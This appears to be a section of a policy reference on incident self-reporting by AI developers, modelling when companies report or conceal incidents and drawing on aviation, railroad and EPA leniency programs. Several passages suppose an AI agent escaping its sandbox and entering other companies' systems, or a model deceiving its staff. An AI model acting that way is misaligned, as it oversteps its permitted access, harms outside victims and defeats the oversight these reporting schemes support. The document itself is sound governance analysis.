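Kaplow and Shavell assume that a company loses nothing by reporting except the reduced fine. AI developers can lose much more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, warns that companies may under-report because they fear exposing intellectual property, and gives weak verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Reporting can also lead to lawsuits, since a regulator's promise not to impose a fine doesn't stop a victim from suing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which concerns insurance for AI agents, cites evidence from cyber insurance that forensic findings get buried because they could be used to show negligence.

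Concealment can also cost more than a fine, since a company that others expose may lose customers, contracts and investors. Putting both kinds of loss into the model, a company reports when

***r + s < p(F + L)***

- *r* is the penalty after reporting.
- *s* is the secrecy cost, meaning what the company loses by the act of reporting itself: know-how, lawsuits, reputation and delay.
- *p* is the detection probability, the chance that an incident the company does not report comes to light anyway.
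- *F* is the penalty for concealment.
- *L* is the commercial loss if someone else exposes the incident.

This inequality is this reference's own extension of Kaplow and Shavell's model, and the values below are illustrative. Suppose the law gives reporters full immunity, so *r* is zero, but reporting would still cost the company $5 million in lost secrecy. A concealed incident has a 10% chance of coming out, which would cost the company a $1 million fine (California's maximum for one violation) and $20 million in lost business. The expected cost of concealment is 0.1 × $21 million, or $2.1 million, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the company keeps quiet despite full immunity.

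The table shows what happens when one of these values changes. The last row combines a large fine for concealment with a substantial penalty for reporters. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Cost of reporting, *r + s* | Expected cost of concealing, *p(F + L)* | Choice | Expected cost of having an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 | 2.1 | Conceal | 2.1 |
| Detection probability rises to 0.3 | 5 | 6.3 | Report | 5 |
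| Secrecy cost falls to 1 | 1 | 2.1 | Report | 1 |
| Fine for concealment rises to 600 | 5 | 62 | Report | 5 |
| Fine for concealment 600, penalty for reporters 56 | 61 | 62 | Report | 61 |

Any one of the three changes is enough to reverse the company's choice, and smaller changes would have been enough too. The company would report if the detection probability rose above about 24%, the secrecy cost fell below $2.1 million, or the fine rose above $30 million. A fine of $600 million is far larger than California's, but the EU's maximum, 3% of annual revenue, would reach it for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

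Immunity is worth at most the fine it removes. If the largest fine is $1 million, full immunity cannot offset a secrecy cost of $5 million. This is a problem for the common proposal to encourage AI reporting through safe harbors, which are legal promises to waive or reduce penalties for companies that meet set conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when combined with safe harbors or other incentives. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also favored safe harbors, and asked how developers would be protected from both legal and reputational consequences. A safe harbor broad enough to block private lawsuits would reduce part of *s*, but it could not stop customers from leaving.

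A regulator could in principle pay for reports, but with the starting values it would have to offer more than $2.9 million for each one. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models institutions that are rewarded for reporting to a shared detection system, and finds that honest reporting depends on whether the reward exceeds the costs of compliance and leaked information. In that model, the more institutions participate, the less each one's report affects its own compliance costs. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would be much less protected from the effect of its own reports.

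The inequality also helps explain why OpenAI quickly admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, although California did not require a report. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so the chance of someone tracing it to OpenAI, *p*, was presumably far above 10%. If *p* were 0.9 and the other values stayed at their starting levels, concealment would cost an expected $18.9 million, and dropping the fine would only reduce that to $18 million. OpenAI may well have had other reasons too. Because the victim had already made the incident public, it is a weak test of whether developers will report voluntarily.

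### Why immunity can weaken prevention

The last column of the table gives the lower of the two costs, since a company will choose the cheaper option. This is what an incident costs the company, and it affects how much the company spends on prevention. Making reporting cheaper can therefore also reduce the incentive to prevent incidents.

Suppose the law gives companies that report no discount on the $600 million fine. The company conceals, and each incident has an expected cost of $62 million. A safeguard that lowers the chance of an incident this year from 30% to 20% is therefore worth $6.2 million to the company, which buys it if it costs $2 million. Under full immunity, the company would report, and an incident would cost it only $5 million. The same safeguard would then be worth $500,000, so the company wouldn't buy it. With a $56 million penalty for reporters, the company still reports,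 and it also buys the safeguard, which is now worth $6.1 million. This follows Kaplow and Shavell's rule that reporting should cost slightly less than concealing, adjusted for secrecy.

Reducing the secrecy cost has a similar drawback. In the table, it makes the company report but lowers the cost of an incident from $2.1 million to $1 million. A higher detection probability also makes the company report, but it raises the cost of an incident, so it improves both reporting and prevention.

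Real incidents also impose costs that immunity doesn't remove, such as repairs and lost computing time, so companies would still have some reason to prevent them. The regulator can strengthen that reason by forgiving the incident but still punishing poor precautions. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) models a system of this kind, with one fine for an accident and another for taking too little care. A company that reports its accident gets a discount on the accident fine only. Guerrero and Innes show that at least a small discount is worthwhile, because it persuades some companies to look for problems while barely reducing their reasons to prevent them. That argument does not extend to complete immunity, and their data from American states suggest that complete immunity led to more pollution.

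An AI law could separate the two in the same way, by waiving the penalty for an agent's escape but fining the developer for switching off monitoring it had promised to run. But if the authority learns that the monitoring was off only from the developer's report, the developer will count that fine as part of *r*.

### Early clean-up

A good reason to accept some loss of deterrence in exchange for reports is that reporting can end harms that would otherwise continue. In the model in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999), companies that report a harm always clean it up, whereas those that conceal it do so only if the regulator catches them.

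Suppose that cleaning up after an incident costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of further harm, for a net benefit of $3 million. If companies conceal 100 such incidents and the regulator detects ten, the other 90 are not cleaned up and $270 million of net benefit is lost. That figure excludes the value of anything the regulator might have learned. Innes also finds that the regulator can impose stiffer penalties on companies that don't report, and so spend less on enforcement.

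Early reports of AI incidents are most valuable when people outside the company have been affected. A developer can repair its own sandbox without telling anybody, so a report adds little to that part of the clean-up. But if its agent entered someone else's systems, the developer can't easily help the victim without revealing what happened. The victim may need to change passwords, check for altered files and save logs before they disappear.

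### Companies that would rather not look

So far the company has known about its own incident. Some companies can avoid the choice between reporting and concealment by never finding out.

The Coors brewery in Colorado paid for an expensive environmental review and learned that beer spilled during manufacturing was releasing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the findings, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation it would not otherwise have discovered. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to show why companies hesitate to investigate themselves. An investigation creates documents and informs employees, which makes the regulator more likely to find any problem the company leaves unfixed.

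They show that ordinary fines cannot correct this. In their worked example, the regulator catches 30% of violators that have investigated themselves and 15% of those that haven't. At those rates, if a leak causes $3 million of harm and the fine is $10 million, a company that knows about the leak has an expected fine of $3 million. This equals the harm, so the company will make any repair that costs less than the harm. But a company that hasn't investigated has an expected fine of only $1.5 million. If the repair costs $2 million, finding and fixing the leak would gain society $1 million but leave the company $500,000 worse off than if it had stayed ignorant, even before it pays for the investigation. If the repair costs $4 million, the company won't fix the leak even if it finds it, so investigating only doubles its expected fine.

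The same problem undermines some of the encouraging rows in the table. When the detection probability is 0.3, a developer that knows about an incident reports it, because reporting costs $5 million and concealment has an expected loss of $6.3 million. Suppose instead that the developer never reads its agents' logs, and that this halves the chance of exposure, as in Pfaff and Sanchirico's example. Under a law like California's, where the deadline starts at discovery, it can't be fined for concealing an incident it never discovered. Its expected loss is then 0.15 × $20 million, or $3 million, which is less than the $5 million cost of reporting.

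Raising the fine for concealment to $600 million doesn't make companies look for incidents, because the fine doesn't apply to a company that doesn't know about one. If the probability of detection is 0.1 for companies that look and 0.05 for those that don't, not looking has an expected cost of $1 million, compared with $5 million for finding and reporting the incident. If the $600 million fine also covered incidents that a company should have found, the expected cost of not looking would rise to $31 million, and the company would look. California partly does this with its small fine for companies that break their published frameworks, but only if they committed to monitoring in them.

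Pfaff and Sanchirico would in principle charge companies that haven't investigated a higher fine. In the example of the leak, $20 million would do, because 15% of $20 million is the full $3 million of harm. The difficulty is that regulators rarely know how hard a company has looked, so they propose three substitutes:

- **How the regulator found the violation.** A revealing internal document suggests that the company had investigated, so the fine should be lower when such a document led to the discovery. In their example, fines of one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one make the expected fine equal to the harm for both kinds of company. (The paper gives the lower figure as one-third, but its equations balance only at one and a third.)
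- **Whether the company disclosed it.** Only a company that has investigated can make a verifiable disclosure, so a discount for disclosure rewards investigation. The weakness is that a company may confess to minor violations in the hope that the regulator won't look for serious ones.
- **Whether the company would have fixed it.** The regulator adds a fine for harms so cheap to repair that any company that had found them would have repaired them. This punishes ignorance directly.

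The last of these fits the case of the misconfigured DNS server from the beginning of this reference. Repairing the server costs very little compared with the harm an escaped agent could do, so leaving it unrepaired is strong evidence that nobody checked properly. The regulator would need to know roughly what repairs cost, which is easier to estimate for a standard network setting than for an unfamiliar flaw in a model's behavior.

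*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for developers that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. This would reward developers for looking for violations, but in the examples above the company already has full immunity and still prefers not to know. The proposal would work better alongside a penalty for not looking.

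Developers have other reasons to watch their systems. They need logs to improve their models, and an escaped agent could damage the developer itself, so they seem unlikely to remain completely ignorant of failures. A more plausible danger is that a company stops investigating too early, for example by recording that an agent contacted an outside server but never checking what the agent did there.

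### Employees, future inspections and unclear duties

The inequality treats a company as a single person who makes all the decisions and bears all the consequences. In practice, an engineer might lose her job for reporting that she left the monitoring off, even if the company would benefit from the report. A manager might hide an incident until after a product launch because he expects to have changed jobs by the time anyone discovers it.

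Angelucci and Han, in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (2015), model employers and employees separately. Employees decide whether to do something that benefits them but harms their employer and the public, and employers write contracts that either prevent or tolerate it. Offering employees who confess a smaller penalty than they could expect if they stayed silent makes the harmful act more tempting, but deterrence still improves overall, without more frequent audits. When employees are indifferent to risk, complete amnesty for those who confess is best. Employers that report their staff's misconduct receive only a partial reduction. Forgiving an engineer and forgiving her company are therefore separate decisions, and the case for full forgiveness is stronger for the engineer.

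Companies also deal with the same regulator for years. Stafford, in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, models this repeated relationship and finds that promising companies lighter enforcement in future makes them more willing to audit, repair and disclose accidental violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that regulators shift their scrutiny away from companies that disclose voluntarily. With the starting values, a developer that expected a report to save it $3 million in future inspections would face a net cost of $2 million, just below the $2.1 million expected cost of concealment, and would report. But Stafford also finds that companies may, under reasonable conditions, use self-policing as a substitute for deliberate compliance. A developer could earn a reputation for candor by reporting accidents, then use the lighter scrutiny to commit deliberate violations.

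Finally, a company may not know whether it has to report an incident, and its own lawyers will usually be the first to estimate the odds. If it thinks the incident probably falls outside the legal definition, it will discount the fine. Suppose the fine for concealment is $50 million and the other values are at their starting levels. If the company is certain it must report, concealment has an expected cost of $7 million, so it reports. If it sees only a one-in-five chance that it must, the expected cost falls to $3 million, and it doesn't report. The ambiguity has the same effect as cutting the fine to $10 million.

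## Do staff report more when they are not punished?

The economic models suggest that forgiving an employee who confesses weakens deterrence less than forgiving her employer does. Schemes in aviation and on the railroads let pilots, air traffic controllers and train crews escape the usual penalty, within limits, if they report a mistake. Denmark received far more reports under its scheme, and some American railroads had fewer derailments. But the schemes with measured results changed other things along with the penalty, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from immunity.

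### How a pilot reports to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected reports in the United States since 1976. Suppose a pilot mishears a controller and climbs above the altitude she was cleared for. The current rules appear in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation. If she decides to report, the process runs like this:

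1. She sends an account of the event to NASA, the space agency, within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she learned of it or should have. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else may also file, and the event need not involve a broken rule.
2. NASA's staff screen the report. If it concerns a crime or an accident, they forward it with her name still attached to the FAA and either the Department of Justice or the accident investigators.
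3. Otherwise they may contact her for more detail. They then stamp the strip of the form that identifies her and send it back without keeping a copy. The strip is her only proof that she reported on time.
4. They delete anything else that could identify her or other people in the report. NASA staffs the program with retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots, who can understand a technical account.
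5. NASA publishes its findings, and passes urgent hazards to the FAA and others without names.

The pilot gets two protections. The FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. If it learns of the violation another way, such as from the controller, it may record the violation but will not fine her or suspend her license. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must also not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

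A pilot who suspects that someone noticed her error therefore has a strong reason to file, because reporting has almost no downside for her and removes a penalty she might otherwise face. She gains much less if she is sure that nobody noticed. Still, many people file without needing protection. About 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions, according to AOPA, an association of American pilots.

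Reports grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. That shows that pilots are willing to use the system, but not how many would have reported without immunity, since the total also depends on how much people fly and how many of them have heard of the program. The increase also doesn't show that flying became safer as a result.

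### Why the regulator does not receive the reports

The FAA first tried to run the program itself. United Airlines had warned its own pilots about a hazard but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, and a TWA crash then convinced the industry that it needed to share reports of close calls. The FAA announced a reporting program in April 1975. The program already offered immunity to pilots and controllers who reported promptly, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct, according to an entry from the FAA's official chronology reproduced in the blog Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

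Nobody filed a report under the FAA's program, according to Linda Connell, a later director of ASRS (interview in General Aviation News, 2012). She said pilots would not admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licenses. If she is right, immunity alone did not get pilots to report, and they began only once the reports went to NASA. But the FAA's program had a very short trial, since it took effect on 1 May and the FAA signed its agreement with NASA on 15 August. Connell was also hardly neutral, because she ran the system that replaced it.

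An older program suggests that people will sometimes report to a regulator. The FAA had asked pilots to report near midair collisions voluntarily since 1959. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), it promised, for one year, immunity from enforcement to anyone involved who reported such an event. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1970) extended the promise to the end of 1971. The reports went to the FAA itself, which received enough in 1968 to publish a study the following year.

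The FAA then let the immunity lapse because, by its own account (reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson*, 2007), later data had confirmed the study's findings and the policy was no longer needed. More than three years passed before the 1975 program offered immunity again, this time for hazards of every kind. The FAA's account includes no accident figures and no count of reports before, during or after the immunity, so it isn't evidence that reports rose when immunity began or fell when it ended, or that flying became safer.

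The FAA did draw one lesson from it, writing in a later circular that people's willingness to report depended largely on the agency's ability to keep them anonymous. Pilots can trust that anonymity more easily when someone other than the FAA receives their reports. If a pilot reports to the FAA under a promise of immunity for inadvertent errors, she has to trust it to classify her error as inadvertent after reading her report. If she reports to NASA, the FAA never sees her name. The 2021 circular states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, a record that presumably matters as much as the formal rules.

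### Denmark's 980 reports

In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were not reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared punishment. The chairman of their association described the problem on prime-time television, and parliament passed a new law in 2001. These details are from SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), which summarizes an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider.

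Controllers and pilots who report an incident within 72 hours are now immune from prosecution and discipline. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching a report's confidentiality is an offense, and journalists cannot obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law.

Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reported losses of separation rose less, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports presumably concerned smaller matters, such as technical faults and minor departures from procedure. If the true number of separation losses stayed the same, controllers had previously reported at most 38% of them.

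This is strong evidence of more reporting, but immunity was only part of the change:

- The law made reporting compulsory, with a fine for staying silent.
- The regulator issued detailed lists of events that staff had to report, including equipment failures that would never have led to punishment.
- Naviair briefed its controllers extensively, let them report electronically, and set up an investigation department with six investigators and recording specialists.
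- Pilots had to report too. If a pilot reports an event that a controller caused, the controller keeps his immunity only if he also reports it.

After the last change, a controller who might have hoped that an incident would go unnoticed had to assume that the pilot would report it, and pilots had similar reason to worry about controllers. In terms of the earlier model, the law both lowered the penalty for reporting and raised the probability of detection.

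Naviair believed that it was gathering and sharing information better, and it used its findings to recommend changes. But the published figures don't measure safety, so they don't show whether aircraft came too close to each other less often.

### What happened to accidents on the railroads

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US railroad safety, went further by measuring accidents. Under its Confidential Close Call Reporting System, workers send reports to an outside body, now NASA, which removes their names. A team of workers, managers and FRA inspectors then looks for causes and recommends changes. According to NASA, workers who report get relief from discipline by the railroad and enforcement by the FRA, on terms that each railroad agrees on with its unions and the FRA.

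*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the first four C3RS sites for five years each. Two belonged to freight railroads and two to passenger railroads.

| Site | Derailments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human error fell 41%, from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved | Another site at the same railroad had no significant change (2.15 to 2.35) |
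| 2 | Derailments at damaged switches were 30% lower in months of active use | The same site before the scheme and in months of little use |
| 3 | Derailments in the yard fell 20%, which was not statistically significant | The same site before the scheme |
| 4 | All derailments fell 32% | Areas of the railroad outside the scheme had a 40% fall |

Site 1 provides the most persuasive evidence, because the comparison site makes it unlikely that a change across the whole railroad explains the fall in derailments. The evidence isn't conclusive, however, because Site 1 began with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate. It may have had easier problems to fix, or an unusually bad period may have been ending. Site 1 also seems to have had another safety program running.

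Interviews at Site 2 showed how immunity from punishment could prevent a derailment. When a train ran through a wrongly set switch and damaged it, crews had sometimes repaired the switch themselves rather than tell a manager. If they got the repair wrong, the next train derailed. Once crews could report the damage without being punished, managers could send someone to fix it immediately. Staff at Site 1 also became more candid, as records of one type of incident, mostly run-through switches, rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month.

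Site 2's figures are less convincing than its explanation. The evaluators decided only after the interviews to define a month of active use as one with at least one report of a run-through switch. They adjusted for snowfall, which causes derailments, but something else could still have made the months with reports safer.

Site 4's experience suggests that the number of reports is not a reliable measure of success. Its workers filed more than three times as many reports per eligible employee as those at any other site, yet the scheme had no detectable effect on derailments. Some workers appeared to care more about gaining immunity than about describing what had happened. Workers there also took no part in carrying out the changes the team recommended, unlike those at the other three sites.

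Results from the four sites suggest that immunity can improve reporting and safety, provided the reports contain enough detail and somebody acts on them. The scheme had grown to 23 railroads by August 2022, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog, but the later evidence is less encouraging. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found lower accident rates at participating railroads in some cases but not consistently over time, and could not rule out other causes.

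The railroads' responses to the reports may be part of the reason. Multer and colleagues classified 232 corrective actions and found that 43.5% were administrative or organizational, such as changes to procedures and training. Only 15.5% were engineering changes, which don't depend on workers remembering a new rule.

### Just culture and the problem of carelessness

In a just culture, an organization encourages staff to report and does not punish honest mistakes, but makes clear which behavior it will still punish. Designers of these schemes once spoke instead of a "no-blame culture". The psychologist James Reason, in a foreword for the Global Aviation Information Network, objects that this idea ignores people who repeatedly and willfully do dangerous things. He suggests that only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are blameworthy.

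Identifying that 10% is difficult. A common approach distinguishes four kinds of behavior. In an *error*, someone does something she didn't intend. In *negligence*, she fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. In *recklessness*, she sees the risk and takes it without justification. In a *willful violation*, she knows what will result and goes ahead. Just-culture policies generally protect staff who make errors, punish recklessness and willful violations, and treat negligence case by case.

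Reason proposes two tests for the doubtful cases. The foresight test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average colleague would recognize as making a dangerous error more likely, such as working while drunk. The substitution test is whether an equally qualified and motivated colleague might have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual will achieve little, because the next person to do the job may make it too.

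The European Union wrote this approach into law with Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff to report listed safety events within 72 hours. National authorities may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. Employers may not punish the reporter or colleagues mentioned in the report. These protections do not cover willful misconduct, or cases where someone ignores an obvious risk and takes far less care than the job demands. Like the Danish law, the regulation both requires staff to report and protects them when they do, so one could not tell from a rise in reports alone which of the two caused it.

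Critics of immunity argue that it protects careless people. Fear of punishment can make people think before they act and check for risks they might otherwise overlook. This weakens the defenders' reply that a penalty cannot deter a negligent person because she is by definition unaware of the risk.

The limits on immunity are a better answer. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation cannot have another penalty waived for five years, so immunity gives little protection to habitually careless pilots. In Denmark, an employer can still retrain a controller or remove him from duty if his report shows that he is no longer competent, as long as the purpose is safety rather than punishment. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful even with immunity, because an accident would endanger them too.

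The railroad results also suggest that immunity did not make workers much more careless, since derailments did not rise at any of the four sites. Immunity could still have had a smaller effect that other improvements concealed.

### When the pilot is a model

In aviation, the person who made the mistake is often the only one who knows about it, so reporting depends on her willingness to come forward. An AI agent that escapes its sandbox usually leaves a record on the developer's servers, and promising the agent immunity would be pointless. The engineers who might need protection are the one who set up the sandbox wrongly, the one who switched off the monitoring, and the one who reads the logs and realizes what happened. The last has done nothing wrong, but reporting the escape may delay a product launch.

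For these engineers, the closest precedent is the railroad crew that repaired its own switch. An engineer who finds that she misconfigured a DNS server could correct it in a minute and tell nobody, and the company would learn nothing from the error. Under the substitution test she would probably deserve protection, since a competent colleague could easily have made the same mistake. An engineer who knowingly disabled required monitoring to finish a test sooner would have a much weaker claim to protection, unless his managers routinely tolerated this.

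Staff can't report an incident that nobody has noticed, even if they are promised immunity. Promising immunity to Anthropic's engineers would have exposed the false police tip sooner only if it had encouraged someone to look.

The aviation waiver would also fail to protect AI engineers from the penalties they are more likely to fear, which are losing their jobs or their reputations among colleagues. Pilots fear the FAA because it can suspend their licenses, but AI engineers have no license to lose, and the American state laws fine companies rather than their staff. The railroad agreements and the European regulation are better models than ASRS because they restrict what the employer can do. A developer could adopt similar restrictions without a new law.

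Even then, the company would decide what to report externally. A pilot can write to NASA without asking her airline, but an engineer who reports to her manager has only informed the company. Protecting her should increase the share of incidents the company knows about, but not necessarily the share it passes on. It could also make managers less receptive to internal reports, since each one could trigger California's reporting deadline. Penalty relief for companies and legal protection for whistleblowers address this problem, but a policy of not punishing staff does not include either measure.

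A body like NASA could accept reports directly from engineers, but keeping them anonymous would be much harder than it is with pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. A description of an unusual training run might identify both the company and the team. Railroads have had a milder version of this problem. Multer and colleagues list confidentiality at smaller railroads among the scheme's weaknesses. Site 1 eventually left, despite its fall in derailments, because it did not believe a national database would protect its identity or its employees'. The other freight site also left, though the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a new trial at one of the largest railroads.

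Protecting identities also takes time. NASA holds each railroad report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily connect it with a recent event, and processing can take up to 90 days. If an AI agent has broken into another company's systems, the victim's logs could be deleted before a 90-day delay ends. NASA sends railroads early warnings about urgent hazards, but these can take up to five days. A scheme for AI would need faster warnings, even though a very quick warning may reveal who reported the hazard.

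NIST most resembles NASA among the bodies that already receive AI incident reports, because it sets standards and doesn't fine developers. But the October practices include no rule like the one that stops the FAA from using a pilot's report against her. California's emergency-services office is a weaker match because it is less separate from the attorney general.

Anonymous reports also create a problem for a safety-case regime, because an authority reviewing one developer's sandbox needs to know whether that sandbox failed, and an anonymous report conceals this. The receiving body could publish the flaw without naming anyone, and the regulator could require every developer to show that its own safety case still holds. An engineer who reported a DNS gap, for example, would stay anonymous, and her employer would have to check for the gap like every other developer.

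## Do companies comply better when disclosure earns leniency?

A few companies report their own violations when a regulator offers to drop most of the penalty, but most of what they report is minor. The longest record comes from American environmental law, where companies that disclosed violations later complied better on average, though the improvement seems to have been confined to those that already had clean records. Companies may also continue a violation after disclosing it, as one airline did for eight days in 2007.

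### What the EPA forgives

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run its Audit Policy since 1995. Penalties under the environmental laws generally have two parts. The "gravity" part depends on how serious the violation was, and the "economic benefit" part takes back what the company gained by breaking the law. EPA waives the whole gravity part for a company that meets nine conditions:

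1. The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance-management system.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring or sampling that the law already required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation, whether by investigating or from a third party.
5. It corrected the violation and repaired any harm, in most cases within 60 days.
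6. It took steps to stop the violation from happening again.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, created no imminent danger and broke no existing order or agreement.
9. The company cooperated.

A company that fails only the first condition still gets 75% off. The EPA also will not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the applicable conditions.

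A factory that skips a year of waste sampling might save $50,000 and face a gravity penalty of $200,000. It would owe $250,000 if an inspector found the lapse, $50,000 if its own audit found the lapse and it met every condition, and $100,000 if an employee came across the lapse by chance. Stafford (2007) explains in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* that the EPA doesn't forgive the $50,000 because a factory that could keep its savings would have a reason to break the rule deliberately and then confess. An AI regulator could copy this by waiving the gravity penalty but still charging a developer whatever it saved by not running its monitoring.

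The EPA's definition of discovery is also worth copying. The 21-day disclosure period starts as soon as anyone who works for the facility or acts on its behalf has reasonable, objective grounds to suspect a violation, so a company can't gain time by keeping the news from its lawyers. The period was 10 days until EPA (2000) revised the policy.

### Few disclosures, and mostly about paperwork

According to EPA (2021), more than 10,000 companies and other organizations disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020. But Stafford estimates that the EPA regulated about 1.1 million facilities in 2002, and only 1,158 of them, roughly one in a thousand, had disclosed violations the year before.

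Most of the others presumably knew of nothing to disclose, but some certainly had violations. Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities subject to the hazardous-waste rules. Regulators inspected 3% of them in 2001 and found violations at around a third of those. Regulators choose which facilities to inspect, so the rate elsewhere was presumably lower. Even if it was only a tenth as high, some 20,000 uninspected facilities would have had violations, but only 325 facilities disclosed.

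Companies disclosed mostly minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico examined every case filed in the Audit Policy docket from 1994 to 1999 and compared the disclosed violations with those regulators found themselves. Stafford reports that more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and recordkeeping. The pattern has lasted. According to EPA, more than half of all violations disclosed up to 2020 were failures to file reports under a single law, which gives communities the right to know about hazardous chemicals nearby.

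There are several possible reasons, and they have different implications for AI:

- **The discount is worth most on cheap violations.** A company that saved $5 million by not installing a filter still owes the $5 million after confessing. A company that forgot a form saved almost nothing, so the waiver removes nearly its whole penalty.
- **Paperwork errors are cheap to find.** An auditor can check in an afternoon whether a form went in, while measuring emissions takes equipment and time.
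- **Minor confessions may be a distraction.** These are the "red herrings" that Pfaff and Sanchirico warn about.

The first two explanations don't require anyone to behave badly, and I suspect they account for most of the pattern. But an AI regulator should expect the same pattern. A developer offered a similar deal would probably report late filings and missing logs long before it reported that a model had deceived its staff. Missing logs matter more in a safety-case regime than a missing form does for the air around a factory, because the logs are part of the evidence that the system is safe. Still, a regulator that counted such disclosures as a success would be measuring how well companies file paperwork, and would know little about how safely they operate.

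### Disclosure kept inspectors away

Pfaff and Sanchirico's suspicion that companies disclose small violations as red herrings makes sense only if disclosure reduces scrutiny. The EPA was reluctant to promise less scrutiny. When a commenter on an early version of its auditing policy asked it to take audits into account in enforcement, it replied that giving up inspections was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". Stafford tested whether hazardous-waste facilities that disclosed violations in 2001 were less likely to be inspected in 2002.

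Simply comparing facilities that disclose with those that don't would mislead, because facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose. Stafford therefore estimated the decisions to disclose and to inspect together. To separate them, she relied on laws in some states that gave companies immunity from civil penalties if they disclosed. Such a law reduces the penalties a company risks by disclosing but should not change how often inspectors visit. The table gives her estimates for a typical facility of each kind.

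| Type of facility | Chance of inspection without disclosure | Chance of inspection after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No violations found in 1997–2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation found in 1997–2001 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

Across all the facilities, disclosure cut the chance of an inspection the next year by about four-fifths on average. The estimates are based on only 325 disclosing facilities, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Among the largest waste producers, the effect was in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker.

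The last row is the most worrying because a facility with a poor record was almost ten times as likely to be inspected as one with a good record, yet a single disclosure eliminated the difference. That disclosure could have been as minor as a late form. Stafford calls the period that follows an "enforcement holiday" and thinks there is a real danger that companies will exploit it, but she points out that when so few disclose, the number on holiday at any time is tiny compared with the number that inspectors ignore anyway.

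There are only a few frontier AI developers, so if one earned a year without scrutiny by reporting something trivial, the authority would leave a large part of the industry unchecked.

Stafford also found that facilities with more inspections in the previous five years were more likely to disclose, which fits the economic models, in which a company confesses when it thinks someone may find out. State immunity laws roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of disclosing, but only from about two in 10,000 to four. Laws that only kept audit documents out of court had no detectable effect. When Stafford restricted the analysis to the largest waste producers, the effect of immunity was no longer statistically significant.

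### Did the companies that disclosed behave better?

More disclosure is useful mainly if it makes operation safer. The most favorable evidence comes from *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, in which Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Toffel and Short conclude that regulators were right to inspect these companies less.

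The obvious objection is selection bias, because the companies that disclose may be the better-run ones, which would have improved even without leniency. For example, a capable new environmental manager will probably get a factory to find more of its old violations, disclose them and pollute less.

The 2008 version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But when it divided the facilities by their past records, it found strong evidence of improvement among those with clean records and none among those with more problematic ones. That could mean that self-policing works only for companies with competent staff, or that clean companies would have improved anyway.

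Other studies also find that poor compliers get little from self-policing. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were less likely to follow through if they had poor compliance histories or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. They were more likely to follow through if regulators monitored them heavily or monitored their competitors. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

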